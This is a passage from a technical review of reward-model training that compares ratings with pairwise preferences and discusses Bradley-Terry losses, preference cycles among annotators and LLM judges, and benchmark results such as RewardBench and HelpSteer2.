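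One reward model learned to predict the ratings, and the other learned from the preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People then judged these answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Some judges compared the two answers directly, while others rated answers one at a time.

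In direct comparisons, a randomly chosen Alpaca answer beat DaVinci-003's 33.9% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Using the ratings model to choose the answer raised this to 39.2%, and using the preference model raised it to 45.1%. The table shows the gains over a random answer under both kinds of judging.

| How people judged the answers | Gain from the ratings model | Gain from the preference model |
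|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Rating one answer at a time | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The preference model led by 5.9 points when people compared answers. The ratings model led by only 0.7 points when people rated them, or about four of the 553 instructions, so it is fairer to treat the two models as about equal on that measure. The human results therefore support only half of Bansal and colleagues' conclusion that each format of judging favours the reward model trained in that format.

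When GPT-3.5 is the judge, each reward model clearly does better under the feedback format it was trained on. With RoBERTa-Large as the reward model's network, the ratings model won 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 rated the answers, and the preference model won 47.3% to 43.9% when GPT-3.5 compared them. Bansal and colleagues then converted the ratings into preferences and trained on them with the Bradley-Terry loss, so that both reward models learned the same way. The model trained on converted ratings still did better under rating (46% to 42%) and worse under comparison (45% to 47.3%). The difference must therefore lie in the labels, and the obvious explanation is that GPT-3.5's labels reflect somewhat different qualities in each format.

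This makes many apparent successes of pairwise preferences harder to interpret. Developers often train a reward model on comparisons and then test the result by asking judges to compare its outputs with those of another system. Neither this test nor one that uses ratings shows which answers serve users better. If the format affects which qualities count, a test with comparisons favors the model trained on comparisons, and a test with ratings could favor a model trained on ratings.

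The experiment used no human labels to train these reward models, so it can't show that the way people judge makes one format more reliable than the other. It shows that differences between a language model's ratings and its comparisons can carry over to reward models trained on them. This matters to the many developers who now collect labels from language models.

### Answers that sound better than they are

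A label can also be consistent because the judge keeps rewarding the wrong thing. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rating or ranking makes this more likely when the judge is a language model. The researchers rewrote answers to be more assertive, more complicated or more flattering without changing the facts. Four Llama and Qwen models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, judged the answers by scoring them from 1 to 7 or comparing two at a time.

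In one experiment, Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two answers each judge preferred for questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. They then rewrote the losing answer and asked again. The judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when they compared the answers and about 9% of the time when they scored them. The gap was similar for all three kinds of rewriting and all four judges. It was widest for Llama 3.3 70B, which switched to answers rewritten to be more assertive 42.5% of the time in comparisons and 7% of the time with scores.

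MT-Bench questions are open-ended, and a confident or polite tone could reasonably make some answers better. A second experiment removed this doubt by giving each question three formatting rules that software could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. The judges were told to consider only the formatting, and they could call a tie when comparing answers. A tie was the correct verdict when two answers obeyed all the rules and differed only in style. The judges gave such answers identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons.

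A judge who gives almost everything the same score would also pass this test, so the researchers checked whether scoring could detect real differences. They paired an answer that obeyed all three rules with one that broke some of them. Judges usually identified the better answer in both formats, especially when the other broke more rules, so the scores were not steady merely because judges failed to notice differences. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, accuracy fell sharply for comparisons, particularly if that answer broke only one or two rules, but stayed about the same for scores.

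These results suggest that the main attraction of comparison, its sensitivity to small differences, is also a weakness. When two answers are equally good on the quality that matters, an irrelevant difference can decide the verdict. Hui and Berberich's workers seemed to detect real differences when they had to choose, but the judges in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment chose on style because the answers did not differ in any relevant way.

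The four judges are old by 2026 standards, but newer ones can still be misled. Casu and colleagues tested six recent models with nine kinds of misleading change, such as a made-up claim that 90% of people prefer one of the answers. On average, the models handled 74% to 88% of the changed comparisons correctly. They also repeated their verdicts on unchanged pairs only 81% to 97% of the time, so the misleading material did not cause every failure. The test used only comparisons, so it doesn't show whether scoring would have protected the newer models.

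It is also uncertain whether people would show the same gap between formats. In Bansal and colleagues' human data, length had no visible effect in either format. Preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings did not rise steadily with length. But Alpaca's answers were short, and nobody had rewritten them to be persuasive. A human version of Tripathi and colleagues' experiment would need annotators to rate and compare answers that differ only in style, and a way to check which verdict is correct.

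## Preference cycles in groups of people and in training data

A reward model usually learns from many annotators. Their pooled preferences can form a cycle even if each annotator has a stable, transitive ranking. Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, described this problem in elections, and it applies directly to annotation.

### Condorcet's paradox

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each rank three answers to the same question from best to worst. Ana ranks them x, y, z; Ben ranks them y, z, x; and Cleo ranks them z, x, y. Ana and Cleo prefer x to y, Ana and Ben prefer y to z, and Ben and Cleo prefer z to x. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle.

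A developer who splits these rankings into pairs gets nine comparisons, in which every answer wins three times and loses three times. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which is no better than chance. Its average loss is 0.693 per comparison, whereas a model that could predict 67% for each majority preference would have a loss of 0.637. No other Bradley-Terry scores give a lower loss than equal ones. For example, scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 for x, y and z match the majorities for x over y and y over z, but they give z only a 20% chance of beating x, and the average loss rises to 0.807.

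Asking for rankings doesn't prevent this. A ranking keeps cycles out of one person's data, but Ana, Ben and Cleo all gave rankings.

Equal scores are defensible here because the preferences don't favor any one answer overall. But the reward model would also give equal scores to three answers that everyone found equally good, so the scores don't distinguish disagreement from indifference. A developer watching the loss would see a shortfall of only 0.06 and could easily blame it on careless annotators.

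### When one score per answer is enough

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) worked out when a reward model can represent a group's preferences (*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*). They require only that whenever a majority prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher score. The size of the difference in scores doesn't matter, so the result covers every model that gives each answer a single score. If no pair is tied, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

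If there are no ties or cycles, the majorities put all the answers in a single order, and numbering the answers from the bottom up gives suitable scores. Checking sets of three is enough to rule out cycles, because any longer cycle includes three answers that form a cycle themselves. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, A, C and D do.

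There are six ways to rank three answers. Liu and colleagues estimated by simulation that about 6% of all possible mixes of these rankings produce a cycle. Three annotators who each pick a ranking at random produce a cycle about as often, in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%.

The chance rises as answers multiply. Liu and colleagues prove that with at least three annotators and n answers,

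P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. For three annotators who rank at random, a rough version is easy to derive. Divide the answers into separate groups of three. Each group has a 1 in 18 chance of containing a cycle, whatever happens in the others. Nine answers, the most that InstructGPT's labelers ranked at a time, make three groups, so the chance of a cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)³, or 16%. For 300 answers it is at least 99.7%. The true chances are higher, because this count ignores sets of three that draw on different groups.

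These results depend on how annotators' opinions are distributed. Liu and colleagues assume that each annotator has a strict ranking of all the answers, drawn independently of the other annotators' rankings. In the simplest case, which social choice theorists call impartial culture, all rankings are equally likely, so two annotators agree on a pair half the time, compared with 72.6% of the time for InstructGPT's labelers.

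The more general case uses the Luce model, in which annotators build their rankings one pick at a time, as in the Plackett-Luce model, and each answer's chance of being picked is proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed limits however many answers there are. The Luce model doesn't support Liu and colleagues' strong conclusion that reward-based methods cannot fully capture human preferences. Suppose x, y and z have weights of 3, 2 and 1. In the population, 60% of people prefer x to y, 67% prefer y to z and 75% prefer x to z. There is no cycle, and Bradley-Terry fits these percentages perfectly. A panel of three people from this population still has a 1 in 30 chance of producing a cycle, but the chance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows.

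Under the Luce model, then, the cycles come from the small sample of annotators. The cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows, because the weights stay within the same range and many answers end up nearly tied.

The population itself can have a cycle only if it contains groups with different priorities, as if Ana, Ben and Cleo each represented a third of users. The 6% figure includes such cases, but it gives every mix of opinions equal weight, and real annotators' opinions may be far less varied.

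Some cycles also do little harm. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 51% prefer A to B, 51% prefer B to C and 54% prefer C to A. A fourth answer, D, beats each of them with 51% to 53%. No set of scores matches all six majorities, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would still give D the highest score, which matters most to a developer who wants the best answer.

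The harder case has no answer that, like D, beats all the others. Under the same assumptions about opinions, with three annotators, the chance that such an answer exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers. For these cases, Liu and colleagues favour Nash learning from human feedback, which drops the single score and searches for a mixture of answers that no rival beats more than half the time. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, that mixture gives each answer a third of the time.

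### One label per pair

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025), the same five researchers, Xiao, Shi and colleagues, also explain why reward models might work well despite this result. They start from a problem that can arise even without a cycle. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, Bradley-Terry orders answers by their average share of wins, a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose three annotators rank the answers x, y, z and two rank them y, z, x. Then x beats each of the others by three votes to two, and y beats z by five to none.

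| Answer | Sum of its shares of wins | Bradley-Terry score | Majorities won |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 | 2 |
| y | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 | 0.31 | 1 |
| z | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 | −1.24 | 0 |

Bradley-Terry puts y first because of its unanimous win over z, although 60% of the annotators prefer x to y.

Xiao and colleagues reply that developers usually pay for only one label per pair, since a second would double the cost. Each answer's share of wins against another is then 0 or 1, so its Borda count is the number of comparisons it won. They prove that if one answer won all its comparisons, the fitted model scores it highest, and if the labels form a complete order, the model reproduces that order. Three answers in a cycle have one win each, so they get equal scores.

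This guarantee covers the labels the developer collected, which may not match what most annotators think. Suppose the developer picks one of the five annotators at random for each pair in the table. The labels then make x the overall winner 36% of the time and y 40% of the time, and they form a cycle the other 24%. The reward model fits these labels, but they usually don't make x the overall winner, even though a majority of annotators prefer x to each of the other answers.

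The proof also treats each question's scores as separate. A real reward model uses one network for all questions, so Ana's label on one question affects the scores of similar answers to a question that Ben labelled. This probably brings back disagreements between annotators even when no two of them label the same pair.

If several annotators do label each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose training on the majority verdict alone, counted once. The model then orders answers by the number of majorities they win, which is Copeland's voting rule, and puts x first in the table. The drawback is that a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous vote. Yet Xiao and colleagues want a language model's answers to reflect the size of the majority. They suggest that if 60% of people prefer one of two answers, the language model should give that answer 60% of the time so that it doesn't ignore the minority.

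### Reward models that can represent cycles

Another response to cycles is to give each answer more than one number. The General Preference Model, introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, gives each answer a list of numbers, or vector. In its simplest form, the vector places the answer on a circle, and the model computes

s(i over j) = c × sin(angle of j − angle of i)

where c is a scaling factor. The logistic function turns s into a probability, as in Bradley-Terry. Each answer therefore beats those less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to those less than half a turn behind. Put x at 0°, y at 120° and z at 240°, and set c to 0.8. Each answer then beats the next with a score of 0.69, or a probability of 67%, which exactly matches the preferences of Ana, Ben and Cleo. Larger versions use longer vectors and add up several terms of this kind.

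A network that reads two answers together can represent cycles too, but it has to run once for every pair, or 36 times for nine answers. The General Preference Model runs nine times, the same as an ordinary reward model.

On four datasets made up of cycles, the General Preference Model predicted 100% of the preferences and a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. The paper's abstract compares the Bradley-Terry result to random guessing. However, a model that gives each answer one score can reach 67%, because the best ordering gets two of the three preferences in a cycle right. The Bradley-Terry model came close to 67% on three of the four datasets.

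The researchers built these datasets by switching criteria between pairs of answers, so the datasets don't show that people have such cycles. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-generated ratings for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction following. They looked for sets of three answers in which, for example, A was rated above B for honesty, B above C for truthfulness, and C above A for helpfulness, although no human or machine judge had expressed all three preferences.

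The paper also gives two examples meant to show cycles without a change of criteria. It supports them by describing what "some evaluators" might prefer, but the ratings it prints suggest otherwise. In the example about an arts centre in Mississippi, the supposed cycle requires evaluators to prefer B to C, but C has higher ratings than B on three of the four qualities. Averaging the ratings gives the order C, A, B.

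The General Preference Model also did better on ordinary preferences. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers to each request. The General Preference Model's best version scored 82.3% against 74.9% for Bradley-Terry when both started from a small language model, and 91.9% against 90.6% when both started from a larger one. The benchmark's pairs are separate and contain no cycles, so the gain must come from something other than the ability to represent cycles, such as the extra numbers making the network easier to train.

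The researchers then used both kinds of model to train a chatbot and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0. They made twelve comparisons, covering two sizes of preference model, two training methods and three rounds of training. The chatbot trained with the General Preference Model had the higher win rate in all twelve, but it also wrote longer answers. After AlpacaEval's correction for length, it had the higher win rate in only two.

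Huang and colleagues identified a weakness in this approach. Suppose a fourth answer beats x, y and z, which are spread evenly around the circle. It would need all three to lie within the half turn ahead of it, and no position on the circle allows that. Longer vectors solve this case, but Huang and colleagues prove that for vectors of any fixed length, some more complicated cycle leaves no room for an answer that beats all its members. Their solution is to split the preference into two parts:

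s(i over j) = (r_i − r_j) + cyclic term

The cyclic term works like the General Preference Model, and an answer that beats everything simply gets a high r.

Their test data, again built from UltraFeedback, combined a cycle of three answers with a fourth that beat them all. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned to pick out the best answer, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The split model completed the first stage faster than the General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark in which the model picks the best of four answers, the differences were small.

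| Best average score on RewardBench 2 | Starting from Gemma (2 billion parameters) | Starting from Llama (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Split model | 57.6% | 71.0% |

On the larger network, the General Preference Model was no better than Bradley-Terry, and the split model led by less than one point. Huang and colleagues emphasise the split model's results on questions with several equally good answers, where it scored 74.5% and both rivals scored 73.5%. These percentages fit a set of 102 questions, so the lead amounts to one question. In another version of the split model, removing a constraint that was supposed to help raised the Llama average by 0.6 points, which suggests that differences of this size mean little.

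The split model produced better chatbots, but the cyclic part may not be the reason. In the main experiments, the best length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate with the Gemma-based preference model was 44.8%, and it came from changing the weight of each part during training. The cyclic part had a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the ordinary scores had extra weight throughout. The win rate was 1.75 points lower when both parts had their normal weight from the start.

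The size of the cyclic part doesn't show how cyclic the training preferences were, because the cyclic and transitive parts don't separate cleanly in practice. Separating them requires the vectors to average zero, and in a trained model they did not. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may include some of the transitive order.

### How often language model judges produce cycles

Many developers now get preference labels from language models. Cycles in these labels are easier to study because a model can cheaply compare every pair. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% to 15.3% for language models judging long answers to questions. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

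Other researchers report much higher figures because they count differently. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o compare ten answers to each question. Its preferences contained at least one cycle for 64% of programming questions and 38% of mathematics questions. Ten answers form 120 triples, and a question counts if there is a cycle in any of them. Several of the ten answers may also have been equally correct, leaving GPT-4o no real basis for preferring one over another.

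Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *ELSPR* that, with Qwen2.5-Max as the judge, 68% of answers were part of a preference cycle of any length. This measure can be high even when a judge makes very few mistakes. Suppose a judge compares seven answers in pairs and gets every comparison right, except that it prefers the worst answer to the best. Only 5 of the 35 triples (14%) are cycles, but all seven answers together form one long cycle, so the measure is 100%.

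Yu and colleagues also showed each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the verdict changed. If A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C, all three answers count as non-transitive. Hui and Berberich's crowd workers often produced this pattern when comparing web pages, probably because they missed small differences. Some of the 68% may have the same cause, since the judges in *ELSPR* were less transitive when their instructions allowed ties.

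### Deleting cycles from the training data

Yu and colleagues treat cycles as a sign of bad labels and remove them before training. Their method draws a graph for each question, with a point for each answer and an arrow from the loser of each comparison to the winner. A tie gets arrows in both directions. The method then works in three steps:

1. It finds every group of answers in which the arrows lead from any answer to any other and back. All cycles lie inside such groups.
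2. Within each group, it orders the answers by the number of arrows pointing to them, which is roughly their number of wins.
3. It deletes every comparison that disagrees with the new order.

Cleaning removed about 20% of the labels that Qwen2.5-Max produced. Yu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to act as a judge, using either all the labels or only the cleaned ones. On average, cleaning reduced the share of answers in cycles from 64.3% to 50.5%. Deleting a random 20% of the labels made almost no difference, so the improvement came from which labels were deleted.

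The cleaned labels made the judge much more consistent but barely increased its agreement with human annotators. That agreement rose from 66.5% to 67.1%, a difference of about four questions out of roughly 650 in the test.

Hu and colleagues add up the verdicts of several judges before deleting anything, so that each arrow has a weight reflecting the strength of the preference. They then look for the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose removal breaks every cycle. If the judges prefer x to y by a margin of 3, y to z by 3 and z to x by 1, the method deletes the preference for z over x and gives the order x, y, z. Finding the exact set is very slow for large graphs, so they use an approximation.

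They tested the method by using it to choose the best of ten answers from Qwen2-72B, with three small models as judges. Across five benchmarks, the chosen answers scored 56.1% on average, compared with 54.9% when they combined the judges without deleting cycles. With Qwen2-72B as the only judge, the average was 53.1%. Most of the gain over the single judge therefore came from combining judges, and deleting cycles added 1.2 points.

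They also used the method to choose training examples, picking the best of eight answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the results. An existing reward model scored the trained Llama at 67.2 and the trained Mistral at 63.5. Picking the longest answer each time gave 66.7 and 62.5. The gains are modest, and because they were measured with a reward model, it is unclear whether people would have noticed them.

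Deleting cycles makes sense if the answers have a true order and the cycles come from mistakes. Hu and colleagues prove that, given enough judges, their method recovers the true order with high probability if each judge gets each preference right more than half the time and the judges' mistakes are independent. These assumptions are plausible for programming and mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, though language models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes.

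It is much less plausible for matters of taste. The majority preferences of Ana, Ben and Cleo give the method three arrows of equal weight, so it has to delete one arbitrarily. Deleting the preference for z over x leaves Ana's ranking of x, y, z, and deleting either of the others leaves Ben's or Cleo's. The cleaned data would look consistent because they would represent only one of the three annotators. The method in *ELSPR* would treat the three answers as tied, because each has one win, and discard every comparison.

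### Patterns in models' inconsistency

Recent evidence suggests that language models' inconsistencies are not just random mistakes either. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on four tasks. The models compared pairs of US cities by population, isotopes by half-life, jokes by funniness, and people whom a runaway car might kill. Each task had 50 items, and each model compared every pair many times, with four wordings of the question and the items in both orders.

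The researchers tested a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a model that chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Any judge whose choices come from a single set of scores plus independent random noise will meet it. The models violated the condition by more than chance could explain in nearly every case, and still did so when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

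Choosing A over C 75% of the time would break the condition without creating a cycle, because A is still clearly preferred. But some of the violations were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several transitive orders, as Jim's adviser does from day to day. They fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores, and found that it often predicted new choices better than a single model did. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about the runaway car took the equivalent of 4.9 orders, while Gemma 4 31B's took only one.

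The researchers interpret these orders as plural preferences, which different users might endorse, but their results on factual questions make that doubtful as a general explanation. OLMo 3 7B needed 4.9 orders to compare city populations, even though there is only one right order and it doesn't depend on anyone's values. A model may use different cues for different pairs, such as how famous a city is or which state it belongs to. Having several orders also can't explain every violation, because Gemma 3 12B needed only one order on three of the four tasks and still violated the condition.

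Whatever the cause, inconsistency that follows a pattern is a problem for methods that delete preference cycles, because judges that share the pattern will not make independent mistakes. Adding more such judges could make the wrong order look more certain.

### Cycles in human preferences between chatbot answers

None of these studies measures how often people's preferences between chatbot answers form cycles. The theorem is about hypothetical annotators, the cyclic datasets are artificial, and the measured rates are for language models.

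Even a very large collection of human preferences may not be able to provide the figure. LFQA-HP-1M contains 1.3 million preferences between long answers, drawn from three sources. By far the largest is a collection of comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the dataset treats a later comment as preferred to an earlier one if users' votes gave it a higher score. These preferences can't form a cycle, because each comment has a single score. The voters also weren't judging chatbots. Another source, Chatbot Arena, contains people's choices between chatbot answers, but each conversation has only two answers, and a cycle needs at least three.

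The closest human evidence comes from Chawla and colleagues, who also fitted their mixture to existing crowdsourced judgements about the runaway car. Fitting those judgements took the equivalent of 2.6 orders, which is consistent with groups of people having different priorities. However, the judgements concern moral dilemmas, and several orders do not always produce a cycle.

A developer could measure preference cycles in chatbot comparisons by adapting Birnbaum's test for gambles and having several annotators compare the same sets of three answers in pairs. Pooling their choices would show how often the majority preferences form cycles. Looking at each annotator separately would show whether those cycles come from disagreements between people or from inconsistent individuals. The distinction matters because deleting a careless choice is easier to justify than deleting someone's opinion.

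## Reward models trained on ratings and on preferences

Testing whether ranking makes a reward model more reliable requires enough human ratings and human preferences for the same answers to train on. Bansal and colleagues had too few human judgements for this, so they trained on GPT-3.5's instead. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of human judgement for the same requests and answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The team, mostly at NVIDIA, describes its experiment as the first head-to-head comparison of the two approaches on adequately matched data.

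### Collecting both formats at once

Annotators saw a request and two answers. They rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as too poor to compare. Most pairs had at least three annotators.

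The raters therefore saw both answers together and rated them before choosing between them. The strength of their preference correlated closely with the difference in helpfulness ratings (0.90). The experiment tests whether a number for each answer or a choice between the two makes the better training label. It can't show what happens when a rater sees one answer alone, the condition in which Hsee found reversals.

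Annotators' choices recorded finer differences than their ratings. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Both methods leaned towards the answer shown second, by almost the same margin. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and they rated the second higher in 39.3% and the first higher in 33.9%. This may be because the second answers were better.

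To clean the preference data, the researchers averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair, then dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart and the 22% where the average rounded to zero. That left 6,766 pairs for training, while the ratings cover about 10,000 requests, so the two training sets do not match exactly. The cleaning raised agreement between annotators from 0.489 to 0.878, on a version of kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings. The higher figure for preferences is poor evidence that people agree more when they compare responses, because the cleaning removed the pairs without a clear winner.

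### The loss functions

A reward model trained on ratings learns by regression, which means that it tries to predict the rating itself:

loss = (r − rating)².

If annotators gave an answer 3 for helpfulness and the model gives it 2.5, the loss is 0.25. The other answer plays no part.

For the preferences, the researchers used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and two versions that also use the strength of the preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The margin version comes from Meta's Llama 2, and the scaled version is NVIDIA's own:

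margin loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The table shows the three losses when annotators said that one answer was much better.

| Preferred answer's lead in the model's scores | Bradley-Terry | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

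With a lead of 1, the model has ranked the pair correctly, but the margin loss is still large and pushes the scores further apart. The scaled loss has the same effect as putting the pair into the training data three times. It only makes strong preferences count for more, without setting a target for the gap between the scores. Since annotators probably make fewer mistakes about strong preferences, some of the benefit of the scaled loss may come from giving less weight to bad labels.

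### Ratings held their own

The researchers trained each model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on the 2,985 pairs of answers in RewardBench. Its four categories are ordinary chat, harder chat (a good answer against a great one), safety (refusing an unsafe request or complying with it) and reasoning (correct and incorrect mathematics and code). The overall score is the average of the four category scores.

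| Training data and loss | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, all five qualities | 92.4 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Ratings, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Preferences, Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Preferences, margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Preferences, scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
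| Helpfulness ratings, then margin | 93.0 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then scaled | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Preferences without strengths are the kind of data most often used to defend ranking. Reward models trained on them scored 1.5 points lower than models trained on helpfulness ratings, and the scaled loss cut the gap to 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format doesn't matter much as long as training uses all the information the annotators gave.

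Even the 1.5-point difference is uncertain, because a score near 93% on about 3,000 test items has a standard error of roughly half a point. The researchers also tried three learning rates for each model and reported the saved version that did best on RewardBench itself, which inflates every score by an unknown amount. The models differ more in individual categories than in their totals. Plain Bradley-Terry had the highest reasoning score in the table but trailed the helpfulness model by about four points on both safety and hard chat.

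If anything, RewardBench should have favoured models trained on preferences, because it tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers. It also partly measures agreement with GPT-4, which labelled the better answer in some of the hard chat comparisons. NVIDIA's best model came within about two points of a leading rival on the parts labelled by people, but fell 11 to 19 points behind on the parts labelled by GPT-4.

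Cleaning the data mattered about as much as the choice of format. When the researchers put back the 10% of pairs with widely spread judgements, the score of their best combination fell by one point. Averaging all the annotations, instead of the three most similar, lowered it by another 0.4.

### What the two formats gained together

The highest RewardBench scores came from training on helpfulness ratings first and preferences second. This helped only with the scaled loss, which reached 93.7. With the plain Bradley-Terry loss, the model scored slightly lower than it had after training on ratings alone. Extending the weight changes from preference training further in the same direction raised the 93.7 to 94.1, the top score on the leaderboard in October 2024.

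A control experiment suggests that the preferences added information. When the researchers turned the ratings into pairs and used those for the second stage, the score went from 93.0 to 92.9. Using actual preferences raised it by only 0.7 points, or about 20 test items.

They found a larger difference when they trained chatbots with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. They trained one chatbot on the collected preferences and another on pairs made from ratings, and GPT-4 models judged both.

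| Test | How the judge works | Collected preferences | Pairs made from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | Compares with another model's answer | 40.4% | 32.6% |
| Arena Hard | Compares with another model's answer | 52.8% | 47.7% |
| MT-Bench | Rates each answer from 1 to 10 | 8.66 | 8.61 |

The researchers take this as support for collecting preferences directly. But the advantage is large only when the judge compares answers and almost disappears when the judge rates them, as it did when people judged Bansal and colleagues' answers.

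A reward model trained on ratings also gives scores that can be interpreted without comparing answers. The helpfulness model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means a perfectly helpful answer. The best preference model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the better one of its pair as the worse. A developer who wants to discard every answer below some standard can do so with the helpfulness model but not with the preference model.

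### The comparison in 2026

Bradley-Terry remains the usual choice, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction, calls it the basis of the most common objective for reward models. Newer work tends to combine features of ratings and preferences. For example, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that learns from pairs but gives each answer a probability for every level of a rating scale.

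Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that the margin and scaled losses are improvised. Nothing in the data says that "much better" should count three times as much as "slightly better". Their method learns cut-off points on the difference between two scores. Suppose the cut-offs are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and answer A leads B by 1. An ordered version of the logistic rule then predicts these verdicts:

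| A much worse | A slightly worse | About equal | A slightly better | A much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 20% | 35% | 27% |

If annotators say "much better" more readily than the top cut-off implies, training lowers that cut-off. Ties have their own category, so a developer need not discard them. The weakness is that all annotators share one set of cut-offs, although people differ in how readily they call a tie.

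Afsharrad and colleagues report results that match or beat those of the margin and scaled losses, and their models predict the strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time. These results are progress in using preferences, but they don't show how preferences compare with ratings.

### When order is enough

To pick the best of several finished answers, a reward model only needs to rank them correctly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, call this order consistency, meaning that the model scores one answer above another whenever its true score is higher. Any increasing transformation of the true scores preserves this order. For example, if the true scores of three answers are 2, 1 and 0, a model that returns 8, 1 and 0 picks the same winner, and so does one that returns 50, 49 and −7.

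A Bradley-Terry model is also fitted to the probability of each choice, which is harder than getting the order right. Sun and colleagues therefore tried a simpler method. They split up the pairs, labelled each answer as a winner or a loser, and trained an ordinary classifier to predict the label from that answer alone. The score is the classifier's log-odds of "winner". Suppose the winner of a pair scores 2 and the loser 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is only 0.31, because the order is right. The classifier's total loss on the two answers is 1.44, mostly because it gave the loser a 73% chance of being a winner.

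They compared the methods in more than 12,000 training runs, covering six language models, two datasets of requests, several amounts of data and several levels of noise. An existing reward model provided the labels instead of people, and its scores were treated as the true scores. The labels had more mistakes when two answers had closer scores, with error rates from 5% to 38%. Each new reward model then chose the best of 500 answers, and the researchers measured how much this improved the true score.

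Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As errors increased, the classifiers' performance fell less, and at moderate noise they did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs. Human labels probably have more errors than the range where Bradley-Terry did better. If InstructGPT's labelers all wanted the same thing and disagreed only through mistakes, their 72.6% agreement would imply an error rate of about 16%. But real annotators also differ in taste, while the simulated annotator had only one set of scores.

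If only order matters, the two answers in a pair don't have to respond to the same request. Sun and colleagues found that comparing answers to different requests improved the reward models, especially when answers to the same request were close in quality. But their simulated annotator could place any answer on a single scale, whereas a person might have no opinion about which of two unrelated answers is better, such as a good limerick and a good explanation of income tax.

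### What order leaves out

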